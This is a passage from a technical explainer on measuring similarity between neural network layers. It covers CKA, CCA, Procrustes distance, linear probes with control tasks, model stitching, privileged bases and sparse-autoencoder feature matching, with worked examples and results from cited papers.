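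| Linear CKA | Procrustes, CCA, linear predictivity | One-to-one matching |

The stretched pair explains the first row, and the rotated pair explains the last. Real scores are almost never perfect, so we need to know how far these implications hold for scores that are high but imperfect.

Yamins and Nayebi prove that a linear CKA close enough to 1 forces a small Procrustes error, once rescaling is allowed, and good linear prediction. How close it must be depends on how many directions the layers differ in. A bound from Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, makes this precise. If we rescale both layers so that their Gram matrices have length 1, the squared distance between those matrices is 2 − 2 · CKA, and the Procrustes distance d between the rescaled layers satisfies

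d² ≤ √(R · (2 − 2 · CKA))

Here R is the participation ratio of the difference between the two Gram matrices, roughly the number of directions in which they differ. For the pair with one shared direction and the tenfold standard deviation, R is 126 and CKA is 0.994, so d² can be at most 1.26, and it reaches that limit. If R were 2, the same CKA would keep d² below 0.16. The pair's distance is 0.88 under the normalization used earlier for Procrustes distances, where the maximum is 1.41. The best rotation and rescaling leave 62 percent of the variance in X unexplained.

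The reverse implication also weakens in wide layers. Suppose a layer has 10,000 uncorrelated neurons of equal variance and we multiply one neuron's activations by 10. The normalized Procrustes distance between the original and modified layers is only 0.09, but CKA drops to 0.71. This happens because Procrustes adds up the singular values of XᵀY, while CKA adds up their squares, which gives the largest one much more influence.

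Good linear prediction, by contrast, guarantees nothing about CKA. Yamins and Nayebi demonstrate this with two networks built from the same two neurons, which have equal variance and are uncorrelated. Network A contains M copies of the first neuron and one of the second. Network B contains one copy of the first and M of the second. Each network divides the outgoing weights among the copies, so both compute the same function, and an invertible linear map connects their layers exactly. Their squared singular values are M and 1 in A, and 1 and M in B, which gives

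CKA = 2M / (M² + 1)

This is 0.80 for two copies, 0.20 for ten and 0.02 for a hundred. Linear predictivity is 1 in both directions throughout.

Yamins and Nayebi also propose a version of CKA that removes this effect. It merges duplicate neurons, discards redundant ones and counts each remaining neuron equally. This version must equal 1 if linear maps connect two networks exactly at two neighbouring layers and the task makes real use of every remaining neuron's nonlinearity. But finding the redundant neurons requires the networks' weights as well as their activations, whereas ordinary CKA needs only two activation matrices.

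## Can the same property be read from both layers?

CKA compares two whole layers with one number, but a researcher may care about only one property, such as whether a photograph shows an animal. Linear probes, the simple classifiers or regressions from the first section, test whether that property can be read from both layers.

### Training a probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method for image classifiers. They froze the trained network, recorded a layer's activations for labelled images, and trained a classifier on those activations alone. For a sample with activations x, the probe's output is

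softmax(xW + c)

where W has one column of weights per class, c has one constant per class, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Only W and c change during training, so the probe can't affect the network. Its score is its accuracy on held-out samples, which it didn't see in training. The first layers of a large image classifier can have millions of activations per image, so Alain and Bengio averaged each filter's activations over the image or kept a random subset.

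Linear probes can measure many layers of a network at once. In ResNet-50, which sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes, the probe's error was 94 percent after the first block of layers, 51 percent after the thirteenth and 31 percent after the sixteenth and last. The error fell because later layers put the information about the image into a form that a linear classifier can use. They can't contain any new information about the image, since each layer is computed from the one before.

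### Two layers and one label

A probe predicts a label from a layer's activations, so two probes compare two networks only with respect to that label. Even for that label, two equally accurate probes may make their mistakes on different samples. If the label has two classes and both probes classify 90 percent of the samples correctly, they may agree on as few as 80 percent. Comparing their predictions sample by sample shows how often they agree.

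In the one-shared-direction pair from the previous section, layers X and Y have 64 directions each. One direction is common to both layers, and the other 63 are unrelated. Suppose a sample's label is "yes" if its activation along the shared direction is positive and "no" otherwise. Given enough training samples, a probe can predict the label perfectly from either layer by putting all its weight on that direction. The mean squared canonical correlation is only 0.016, and linear CKA can be anywhere from 0.016 to 0.99, depending on how much the activations vary along the shared direction. If the label instead depends on one of the other 63 directions of X, a probe on X is still perfect, but a probe on Y is no more accurate than guessing.

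### Rotating and stretching a layer

Most researchers add a penalty on large weights to keep a probe from fitting chance patterns. Ridge regression does this for a list z of n numerical label values by minimizing

(1/n)‖z − Xw‖² + b‖w‖²

where b sets the strength of the penalty. With C = XᵀX/n, the covariance matrix of X, the best weights are

w = (1/n)(C + bI)⁻¹Xᵀz

If a rotation Q changes X to XQ, the covariance matrix becomes QᵀCQ. Since QᵀQ = I, the new weights are

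(1/n)(QᵀCQ + bI)⁻¹QᵀXᵀz = (1/n)Qᵀ(C + bI)⁻¹QQᵀXᵀz = Qᵀw

and the predictions are XQQᵀw = Xw, as before. The same holds for new samples, whose activations undergo the same rotation. A ridge probe therefore gives identical predictions for the two layers of the rotated pair, even though none of their neurons match.

Stretching a direction changes the ridge probe's predictions. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated neurons, x₁ and x₂, each with variance 1, and the label is their sum. With b = 1, the probe halves both contributions and predicts 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂. If the first neuron's activations become ten times larger, the probe can read it with a much smaller weight, so the penalty hardly shrinks its contribution. The prediction becomes 0.99x₁ + 0.5x₂, where x₁ is still the original activation. For a sample with x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1.5, the true sum is −0.5. The first probe predicts −0.25, which has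 the right sign, but the second predicts 0.24, which has the wrong sign.

Without the penalty, the weights would adjust to the stretch and the predictions would be the same after any invertible linear transformation, so an unpenalized probe has the same invariance as CCA. A ridge probe is invariant to rotations but not to stretching. It is also invariant to isotropic scaling if b changes along with the variance, which happens automatically when the researcher chooses b separately for each layer by testing many values on held-out samples.

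### Did the probe learn the task by itself?

High accuracy may come from the probe as well as from the layer. To separate the two, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave probes a second task with random labels. They studied ELMo, a language model that produces activations for each word in a sentence, and trained probes to predict the word's part of speech from 45 possible tags. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used it wherever that word occurred. If "dog" drew the tag for a verb, it was a verb in every sentence. A probe can only learn these labels by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

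selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

The next table gives the results in percent. The control accuracies in the last two rows are calculated from the other two columns. An MLP probe is a small neural network with one hidden layer. The untrained layers have random weights and take ELMo's word vectors as input.

| Layer | Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
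|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | MLP, 1,000 hidden neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | MLP, 10 hidden neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained layers | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The large MLP probe was barely more accurate than the linear one on parts of speech, but it could memorize almost all the random tags. Its accuracy is therefore weaker evidence about the layer being probed. Shrinking the probe's hidden layer to 10 neurons helped, but dropout, then the most popular way to constrain probes, didn't reliably help.

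Part-of-speech probes are more accurate on layer 1 of ELMo but more selective on layer 2. Hewitt and Liang suggest that individual words are easier to recognize in layer 1, which helps a probe guess their part of speech even if layer 1 represents parts of speech no better than layer 2. The same could happen when comparing two networks, so a half-point gap in accuracy is weak evidence that one represents a property better.

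Later researchers adapted the idea to other kinds of labels. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffled the true labels ten times, trained a probe on each shuffled set and, for numerical labels, reported

error reduction = 1 − (error on the real task / average error on the shuffled tasks)

This score is 1 for a perfect probe, 0 for one that does only as well as on shuffled labels, and negative for one that does worse.

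A control task should preserve any shortcut available to the probe. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a hidden state from a language model's chain of reasoning would succeed when patched into the model. States from early in the chain succeeded more often, so a probe could do well from a state's position alone. One control therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5.

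*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that a layer can't help a probe learn random labels. Its prompting-based probe scored 74.48 percent on a part-of-speech control task, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test had suggested the opposite. Hewitt and Liang's results support the objection, because the same linear probe scored between 65.2 and 75.7 percent on the control task depending on the layer. Control accuracy therefore partly measures how easy the words are to recognize in that layer.

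*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still treats high selectivity as a sign that a layer really encodes the property. That seems too strong, because random layers on top of word vectors reached a selectivity of 20.6. Even when selectivity is high, comparing the trained network with an untrained one remains a useful check.

### Readable but unused

A probe can read a property from a layer even if the network doesn't use that property. For example, if a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, a probe can still read whatever the neuron represents, but setting the neuron's activation to zero would leave the network's output unchanged.

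Even random layers can make a property easier to read. Alain and Bengio put probes on a small, untrained classifier of handwritten digits. The probes' error fell from 8 percent to 2 percent across the random layers, with most of the drop at the first ReLU. The classifier's output weights were also random, so it couldn't have used this improvement to classify digits well.

A network can use information that a linear probe can't read. Linear probes on the early layers of ResNet-50 have errors around 90 percent, yet all the information the later layers get about the image passes through those early layers. Low probe accuracy on an early layer may just mean that the information isn't in linear form yet.

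To find out whether a network uses a property, researchers have to change the activations and see what happens to the output. Lampinen and colleagues, for example, pushed activations along a direction until the network's answer to one question reversed. When comparing two networks, researchers can also feed one network's activations into the other.

### Stitching one network to another

Model stitching connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another. Lenc and Vedaldi proposed it in 2015, and Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, developed it into a way of comparing networks. Let X be a layer of the first network and Y a layer of the second. The researcher freezes both networks and trains only a p1 by p2 matrix S, usually with a constant for each neuron, so that the second network can continue from XS instead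 of Y. In convolutional networks, S mixes the filters in the same way at every position of the image. The stitching penalty is

penalty = error of the stitched network − error of the second network

A penalty of 3 percentage points means that accuracy falls by 3 points when the first network's early layers replace the second network's. A CKA score has no such direct interpretation.

Bansal and colleagues trained pairs of networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 from different random starts and could stitch each pair at any layer with a penalty close to zero. This was true of several convolutional designs and a vision transformer. Stitching also worked between ImageNet classifiers trained with labels and networks that had learned their features without labels. In a similar experiment on CIFAR-10, the penalty was never more than 3 points, while CKA ranged from 0.35 to 0.9 depending on the layer.

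A matrix with many adjustable weights might have learned the task by itself, so the researchers also stitched in an untrained network. The penalty was high, especially at later layers. The low penalties between trained networks therefore depend on what those networks had learned.

Stitching can ignore anything the second network doesn't need. Suppose we add 1,000 random neurons to a layer of 64, all uncorrelated and with equal variance. CKA between the old and new layers is √(64/1,064) ≈ 0.25, but the stitching penalty is zero because the stitching matrix can give the random neurons zero weight. The result of stitching also depends on which network supplies the early layers. Early layers trained on 25,000 images improved a network trained on 10,000, whereas early layers trained on 5,000 made it worse, especially when they included the middle of the network. CKA is the same in both directions,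 so it could only have shown that the layers differed.

Later experiments suggest that networks can stitch well without being similar. Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023), in *Model Stitching*, connected late layers of small residual networks to much earlier layers of others and still got high accuracy. They suspect that the stitching layer often produces activations that happen to give the right answers but differ from those the second network normally receives.

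Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, studied another failure, which Smith and colleagues had reported the same year. They trained one network on CIFAR-10 images with an added pixel whose colour indicated the class. Networks trained this way did barely better than guessing on ordinary images. But when the researchers stitched this network to a normal classifier, using images with the added pixel, its deep layers appeared highly similar to the classifier's. Both networks could identify the class in these images, although the first relied on the pixel and the classifier relied on the pictured object.

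The stitching layer could even use a cue that neither network had learned. When the researchers added the pixels only to the images used for stitching, the stitched network came to rely on them, so the pixel's colour must have been readable from the first network's activations.

Their remedy is to train the stitching layer on synthetic images. They make one for each training image by adjusting random noise until the first network's activations nearly match those for the real image. The stitching layer then learns to reproduce the second network's response to the synthetic image. If the second network relies on features the first doesn't use, it responds differently to the synthetic and real images, so what the stitching layer learns doesn't carry over to real images. With this change, the similarity between the pixel-reading network and the normal classifier fell to chance level, while networks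 that differed only in their random starts kept much more of their similarity. The method also greatly reduced the use of new cues. However, Athanasiadis and colleagues had no independent measure of similarity to check it against, so they judged it by whether the results matched their expectations. They also tested only image classifiers.

### CKA and CCA as averages over labels

Probes and stitching depend on a chosen task, while CKA and CCA seem to involve no task at all. Harvey and colleagues show that both can be understood as averages over many probes. As before, z is a list of label values for the n samples. For layer X, consider the weights w that maximize

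(1/n)zᵀXw − ½wᵀGw

The first term rewards a readout Xw that follows the label, and the second penalizes the weights in a way that depends on the matrix G. Setting the derivative to zero gives w = (1/n)G⁻¹Xᵀz, so the best readout is

Xw = KXz, where KX = (1/n)XG⁻¹Xᵀ

Layer Y has its own G and its own best readout, KYz. One way to measure how well the two readouts agree is their dot product:

zᵀKXKYz = Σₛₜ zₛzₜ(KXKY)ₛₜ

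Now average this over random labels with variance 1 that are uncorrelated between samples, so that one sample's label reveals nothing about another's. The average of zₛzₜ is then 1 if s and t are the same sample and 0 otherwise. Only the diagonal of KXKY remains, and the average agreement is tr(KXKY). Dividing by the typical sizes of the two readouts gives

score = tr(KXKY) / (‖KX‖ · ‖KY‖)

The choice of G determines which similarity measure this score equals. Setting G = bI penalizes long weight vectors, as in ridge regression. KX is then XXᵀ/(nb), the constants cancel, and the score is linear CKA. Setting G to the covariance matrix C penalizes large readouts, because wᵀCw is the readout's variance. Then KX = X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ = QXQXᵀ, where QX is the orthonormal basis used for CCA. The numerator becomes ‖QYᵀQX‖², the sum of the squared canonical correlations, and the denominator is √p1 · √p2.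 For layers of equal width with no redundant neurons, the score is therefore the mean squared canonical correlation, R²CCA. The ridge probe lies between these two cases because its G = C + bI combines both penalties.

This example uses the cat-and-dog layer X and the invented layer Y from the section on CCA. Averaging over four labels gives the same result as averaging over all possible labels, because the four are perpendicular to each other. The middle column leaves out the constant 1/(nb)².

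| Label | Agreement with G = bI | Agreement with G = C |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog 1, car and lorry −1 | 2,304 | 4 |
| Cat and car 1, dog and lorry −1 | 576 | 1.44 |
| Cat and lorry 1, dog and car −1 | 0 | 0 |
| All samples 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 720 | 1.36 |
| Average after normalization | 0.41 (CKA) | 0.68 (R²CCA) |

For the first label, animals against vehicles, the readouts from the two layers are perfectly correlated under both penalties. For the second, their correlation is 0.6. For the third, the readout from X is zero for every sample, because that label is linearly related to Y but not to X. A CKA of 0.41 is not enough to determine these three results.

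Agreement can be negative. Harvey and colleagues show that the highest and lowest agreement over all labels of length 1 are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of (KXKY + KYKX)/2. In the example with G = bI, these are 576 and −48. The lowest agreement occurs when the label is proportional to −1 for the cat, 1 for the dog, 3 for the car and −3 for the lorry. The readout from X then ranks the cat above the dog, and the readout from Y reverses that order.

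Researchers usually care about labels that tend to group similar inputs, but the labels in this average are random, so they are as likely to separate two photographs of cats as to group them together. Labels that produce large readouts also count for more, because the score divides one average by others. Under CKA's penalty, these labels follow high-variance directions, so CKA is close to 1 for the one-shared-direction pair when the shared direction is strong, even though 63 other labels can be read from one layer and not the other.

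Researchers interested in particular labels could average over those instead. If Kz is the average of zzᵀ over the chosen labels, the average agreement becomes tr(KXKzKY). This still measures only whether the two readouts agree. If neither layer contains much information about a label, both readouts may be poor and still agree.

### Information that a given reader can use

Whether a property is readable depends on what is trying to read it. Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, build a theory of similarity on this point. They start with a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. The usable information in layer X about label z is

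I(X → z) = H(z) − H(z | X)

where H(z) is the lowest average loss that a predictor in V can achieve without seeing the activations, and H(z | X) is the lowest it can achieve with them. For a yes-or-no label with equal numbers of each, H(z) is 1 bit. If the best linear probe gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 every time, its loss is 0.15 bits, so the layer has 0.85 bits of linearly usable information. Ordinary information can't increase from one layer to the next, but usable information can, as it does in ResNet-50.

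The theory gives the stitching penalty a precise meaning when researchers measure it as loss instead of error. If stitching X to the second network raises the loss by 0.2 bits, Y has 0.2 bits of usable information about the label beyond what X has. Here V consists of the second network's later layers, with or without a stitching map in front. A negative difference counts as zero. Because X may also have information that Y lacks, Almudévar and Ortega require stitching to work in both directions before they call two layers functionally similar. In their experiments, one direction often worked much better than the other.

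They also prove that two layers with the same usable information about detailed labels have the same usable information about any coarser labels derived from them, provided V can make the same simplification. Layers that match on the coarser labels may still differ on the detailed ones. They tested this on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes fall into 20 larger groups. Similarity was at least as high on the 20 groups as on the 100 classes, with a few exceptions they attribute to noise in training. In the extreme case, where the label is the entire input, two layers that match on this label must also match on every label the input determines.

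Real layers never match perfectly, so the researchers compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 image classifiers. They measured how much of the variance in each layer the other could explain, and used the lower of the two shares as the pair's representational similarity. When this was close to 1, nearly all pairs could be stitched in both directions with at least 95 percent of the original accuracy. Many pairs with low similarity could be stitched equally well, presumably because they differed in ways that didn't matter for the labels. This supports the view that geometric similarity is sufficient but not necessary for networks to share a function. However, a similarity just below 1 doesn't guarantee a shared function. In the networks of Lampinen and colleagues, the answer to the hard question took up about 5 percent of the variance, so a layer could lose it completely and still explain 95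 percent.

CKA followed the variance explained by the best rotation and scaling closely across pairs of fully connected layers, with an R² of 0.937, compared with 0.650 for SVCCA. Almudévar and Ortega describe CKA as a proxy for usable information on this basis, but the relationship is empirical and doesn't hold for all layers. In the strongest version of the one-shared-direction pair, CKA is 0.99 while the best rotation and scaling leave 62 percent of the variance unexplained. The experiments covered only image classifiers trained with labels, none of them transformers.

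### An over-deep network

Probes and CKA can be more convincing together than either is alone. For example, in the CIFAR-10 network from the previous section, which Kornblith and colleagues made eight times as deep by repeating its layers, CKA was high between the last layer and more than half of the others. Doubling the depth this way improved accuracy, but adding more layers after that reduced it.

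Despite the high CKA, the later layers could still have been refining directions with little variance. But probe accuracy levelled off early in this version, whereas it rose steadily with depth in the shallower ones, so the later layers weren't making the classes easier for the probes to distinguish. The probes alone couldn't show whether those layers were rearranging the samples without affecting the classes, but the high CKA makes a large rearrangement unlikely.

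## Does a rotation matter to the network itself?

Procrustes distance, CCA and linear CKA all treat a layer and its rotated copy as identical. This makes sense if the rest of the network could work equally well with either version. That depends largely on whether the rotation comes before or after the activation function.

### Before or after the ReLU

This example uses a layer with two neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, called its pre-activation, and ReLU then sets negative values to zero. The table shows three inputs passing through this layer, with and without the 45-degree rotation [0.71 0.71; −0.71 0.71].

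| Input | Pre-activations | After ReLU | Pre-activations, rotated | Rotated, then ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 5) | (1, 5) | (−2.8, 4.2) | (0, 4.2) |
| B | (2, 4) | (2, 4) | (−1.4, 4.2) | (0, 4.2) |
| C | (5, 1) | (5, 1) | (2.8, 4.2) | (2.8, 4.2) |

If we rotate the activations after the ReLU, they take the values in the fourth column, and the next weight matrix can undo the rotation. But no ReLU layer could have produced these values, because two of them are negative. If we rotate the pre-activations instead, the ReLU sets the negative values to zero, and A and B become identical. No later layer can then distinguish them, even after retraining.

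Permutations are the only rotations that the next layer can undo for every possible input. To see why, let z be a row of p pre-activations and suppose that some weight matrix M undoes the rotation Q, so that

ReLU(zQ)M = ReLU(z) for all z

The right-hand side can vary in all p directions, so M must be invertible. If z is −1 for neuron i and 0 for all others, the right-hand side is zero, and since M is invertible, ReLU(zQ) must be zero too. Here zQ is minus row i of Q, so row i has no negative entries, and the same holds for every other row. The rows of Q are also perpendicular, and two perpendicular rows without negative entries can't both be nonzero in the same column. Each of the p rows therefore has exactly one nonzero entry, each in a different column, so Q is a permutation.

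A real network receives only some of the possible inputs, so other rotations may do little harm in practice. Still, the proof is a reason to consider measures that are invariant to fewer transformations. Klabunde and colleagues list one such measure, a variant of the Procrustes distance that is invariant only to a set of linear transformations associated with ReLU.

### Rotating one network in small steps

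If ReLU makes some axes better than others, separately trained networks might end up with similar axes. Khosla and Williams tested this on two convolutional architectures, ResNet20 and VGG16, trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. They drew a random rotation Q and applied a fraction of it, Qᵅ, to one network's activations X, increasing α from 0 to 1. For example, if there are two neurons and Q rotates the plane by 60 degrees, α = 0.5 rotates it by 30. At each step they computed the soft-matching score s(XQᵅ, Y), where Y is the other network's activations.

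CKA would be the same at every step, but the soft-matching score fell steadily as the rotation increased. If the two networks' axes were unrelated, the score should hardly have changed, because the original axes would be no better than random ones. The same thing happened in early and late layers of ResNet20 networks with different random starts, between ResNet20 and VGG16, and between networks trained on the two datasets. Khosla and Williams plot the scores as curves without giving numbers, and describe the networks' axes as similar "though obviously not identical". Yamins and Nayebi cite a larger 2025 study by Kapoor and colleagues that also found matching scores meaningfully above chance.

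The matching score can fall after a random rotation even when no individual neurons correspond. Suppose that higher contrast in an image raises every activation in both networks, that contrast accounts for 30 percent of each neuron's variance, and that the remaining variance is unrelated across neurons. Every neuron in X then has a correlation of 0.3 with every neuron in Y, so the matching score is 0.3 although no neuron has a counterpart of its own. A random rotation mixes the neurons of X with positive and negative weights. Contrast now raises about half of the rotated neurons and lowers the others, so the average correlation drops to about 0. A second baseline, such as a pair of untrained networks, would help detect this kind of overlap.

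### Retraining around a rotation

In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) tested whether a network can adapt to a rotation. They trained a small convolutional network to 92 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. Then they applied a random rotation to the first layer's pre-activations, froze that layer and retrained all the later layers on the same images. Next they rotated and froze the second layer, and so on through the network.

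Retraining couldn't undo each rotation, as it could have in a network without activation functions, and accuracy fell significantly. The error grew as the researchers froze more layers, and it rose about as much as when they gave the frozen layers random, untrained weights. Rotating only one layer at a time also raised the error, especially deep in the network. The error rose less for the first few layers, which fits an earlier finding that random features can replace the early layers of a vision network without much loss.

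The experiment shows that a random set of axes is much worse than the learned one, but other good sets may exist. Brown and colleagues therefore also compared separately trained ResNet20 networks, up to 32 times the standard width, by matching their neurons one-to-one. The matching score barely changed with width and stayed far from 1. Except among the narrowest networks, untrained pairs matched better than trained pairs.

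Successful weight averaging is weak evidence that wide networks learn the same neurons. Earlier studies reordered one network's neurons to match another's, then averaged the two networks' weights. For wide networks trained on CIFAR-10, this raised the error by less than 2 percentage points. But Brown and colleagues found that averaging also works better in wider networks without reordering. Even averaging a trained network with a random one did less damage as width increased. Wide networks seem to tolerate noise in their weights, so averaging could work even if their neurons don't correspond.

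The researchers made the axes agree more closely by training one network, copying its early layers into a second network, freezing them, and training the rest of the second network from a new random start. Freezing just two blocks of layers significantly raised the matching score in the later layers, both in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 and in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. Sharing the early blocks also made the later layers of one network work better on the other's activations without a stitching matrix.

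The linear path through the residual connections doesn't seem to be the cause. These connections add a block's input to its output, so they might pass the early layers' axes on to later layers. But when the researchers removed the activation function that follows these connections in ResNet20, which made the path fully linear, the results were largely the same. Whatever the cause, the choice of axes in later layers depends partly on the early layers, which suggests that several choices are about equally good.

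### Privileged axes and shared axes

Khosla and Williams conclude that networks converge on similar axes, and Brown and colleagues argue that they don't. The two papers compare trained networks with different baselines, so these conclusions may not contradict each other.

| | Khosla and Williams | Brown and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The same trained pair, with one network rotated at random | A pair of untrained networks |
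| Trained pair compared with the baseline | Higher | Lower, except in the narrowest networks |

Both results can be true. In an invented example, a trained pair has a matching score of 0.4, which falls to 0.2 after a random rotation, while an untrained pair scores 0.5. The trained networks' axes are then related, but their neurons are less alike than they were before training. This may be because untrained neurons respond mostly to simple properties such as brightness or contrast, as in the constructed case, and training makes them more varied. Rotating one of two untrained networks and matching again would show how much of the effect found by Khosla and Williams was there before training. Neither paper reports this test.

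The papers also set different standards. Khosla and Williams ask whether the match is better than chance. A modest score can meet that standard but still fall short of the one Brown and colleagues use, which is that the networks be nearly the same apart from the order of their neurons.

A layer has a privileged basis if its axes matter to the network, so that rotating them at random does damage. Networks have a shared basis (Brown and colleagues call it convergent) if separate training runs arrive at the same axes. A layer can have a privileged basis even if its axes differ from one training run to the next.

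For example, here are two networks in which a layer of four ReLU neurons passes two numbers, u and v, to a linear layer.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | ReLU(u) | ReLU(−u) | ReLU(v) | ReLU(−v) |
| Network B | ReLU(u + v) | ReLU(−u − v) | ReLU(u − v) | ReLU(v − u) |

In A, neuron 1 minus neuron 2 gives u, and neuron 3 minus neuron 4 gives v. In B, the same differences give u + v and u − v, and half their sum is u, so both networks work perfectly. But if u and v are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, the best match for any neuron in the other network has a correlation of only 0.64.

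The axes still matter within each network. After a random rotation of A's pre-activations, the four neurons respond to four unrelated combinations of u and v. No two of these combinations are opposites, as u and −u were, and no weighted sum of the four activations gives u or v exactly. A few rotations still allow u and v to be recovered exactly, including the one that turns A's pre-activations into B's (up to scale), but nearly all others prevent it.

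The retraining experiment is evidence that the basis is privileged. The matching scores suggest that separately trained networks share it only in part. Measures that ignore rotation therefore discard information about the basis, which matters to each network even when separately trained networks don't share it.

### Similar CKA, different neurons

Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, changed how individual neurons respond to digits while leaving the geometry of the samples almost intact. They trained small convolutional networks to recognize handwritten digits and added a second training objective, weighted by λ, that pushed neurons with the same preferred digit to respond alike. As λ increased, neurons that had responded to several digits came to respond mainly to one.

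To measure this change, the researchers treated each neuron as a point whose coordinates are its responses to the stimuli. They checked how well they could match the pattern of distances between neurons in one network to the pattern in another. The score, called Gromov-Wasserstein similarity, is 1 when the two patterns are the same. Roughly, it compares how two networks arrange their neurons, while CKA compares how they arrange their samples. The next table compares networks with the ordinary one, for which λ = 0.

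| λ | Accuracy | CKA | Gromov-Wasserstein similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.5% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 98.5% | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 98.5% | 0.99 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 98.4% | 0.98 | 0.47 |
| 50 | 98.3% | 0.94 | 0.28 |

Bertram and colleagues then trained 20 networks with λ = 0 and 20 with λ = 10. Average CKA with the baseline was 0.976 for both groups, and neither RSA nor a Procrustes score differed significantly between them. Gromov-Wasserstein similarity was 0.958 for the ordinary networks and 0.502 for the clustered ones.

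The clustered networks also had stronger connections between neurons with the same preferred digit. A measure of this in the second convolutional layer rose from 0.28 to 0.50. On heavily blurred digits, the clustered networks' average accuracy was 28.2 percent, compared with 31.8 percent for the ordinary networks. This gap is small, and it was significant only when the researchers averaged over several levels of blur.

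A similar pattern appeared in recordings of 1,139 neurons from the mouse retina and 630 from V1, the first visual area of the cortex. Comparing the best-chosen 5 percent of neurons with the full population brought the scores tested, including RSA and CKA, close to their maximum. The scores were also high for samples of about 100 neurons, whether these were spread across all response types or concentrated in a few. One exception was the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which in one V1 dataset fell from 0.80 for the spread-out sample to 0.20 for the concentrated one. In a vision transformer, correlation-based scores also stayed high for both kinds of sample.

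These results show that two networks can have a high CKA even when their neurons divide the work quite differently. They are weaker evidence that the difference matters to the network, since accuracy on ordinary digits hardly changed. As Bertram and colleagues acknowledge, the extra training goal altered both how selective the neurons were and how they were connected, so the experiment can't show which change affected performance on the blurred digits. They tested only a shallow network, and they haven't checked their measure against known differences in circuits.

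Comparing distances between neurons does not replace neuron matching either. In the rotated pair of 64-neuron layers, the neurons within each layer are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so they are all equally far apart. Comparing these distances directly would show no difference between the two layers, although no neuron in one has a close match in the other.

### Are neurons the wrong unit?

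Some researchers accept that rotation-invariant measures miss something but doubt that comparing single neurons is the right way to find it. They think the meaningful units are features, which neurons mix when a network represents more features than it has neurons, an arrangement called superposition. If two networks mix the same features differently, their neuron-matching scores are lower. Dravid and colleagues explained the shrinking share of matched neurons this way.

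Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, calculated how much this lowers the scores. Suppose the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance. If a neuron in X responds to one feature and a neuron in Y mixes n features equally, including that one, their correlation is

r = 1/√n

or 0.58 for three features. For 64 features it is 0.125, the same value as in the rotated pair. If both networks mix features in twos, but one pairs features 1 and 2 while the other pairs 2 and 3, the correlation is 0.5.

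A sparse autoencoder is meant to undo this mixing. It is a small network, trained on a layer's activations, with a hidden layer that is usually much wider than the layer itself. From an activation vector x it computes feature activations f and then tries to reconstruct x from them:

f = ReLU(xE + b), x ≈ fD

Training adjusts E, b and D to keep the reconstruction error low and only a few features active at a time. Researchers can then match features instead of neurons between networks.

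If we rotate the activations from x to xQ, the autoencoder can use QᵀE and DQ in place of E and D. The features and the error stay the same, so rotating the layer doesn't change how well an autoencoder can do. Feature matching can therefore compare individual units without depending on the rotation, whereas CKA and neuron matching each have only one of these two properties.

Longon and colleagues tested the idea on pairs of small networks that compressed 64 artificial features into 8, 16 or 32 neurons. Almost every neuron had a best match below 0.5, even though the networks shared many features. Replacing neurons with autoencoder features sharply raised the soft-matching score for the networks with 16 and 32 neurons. With 8 neurons the score fell, perhaps because the two networks represented few of the same features. The researchers also report gains in the deep layers of image classifiers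 trained on ImageNet.

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared two language models, a Pythia transformer with 160 million parameters and a Mamba model of similar size. Mamba has no attention heads and processes text through a state that it updates with each token. They trained a separate autoencoder with 24,576 features on each layer of both models, then ran the models on a million tokens. For each Pythia feature, they recorded the highest correlation with any Mamba feature.

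| Pythia features compared with | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Mamba features | 0.74 |
| Features of a Pythia model with another random seed | 0.76 |
| Features of the same Pythia model, from autoencoders with another random seed | 0.81 |

More than 30 percent of Pythia features had a correlation above 0.95 with a feature in Mamba. Matching neurons instead of features showed almost no similarity between the two models. Switching to a different architecture reduced feature similarity only a little more than switching to a different random seed. Retraining the autoencoder on the same model lowered the average correlation from 1 to 0.81, so much of the remaining gap probably comes from the method rather than the models. Matched features also tended to be at similar relative depths. For instance, a feature in layer 4 of Pythia's 12 layers would most likely match one around layer 8 of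 Mamba's 24.

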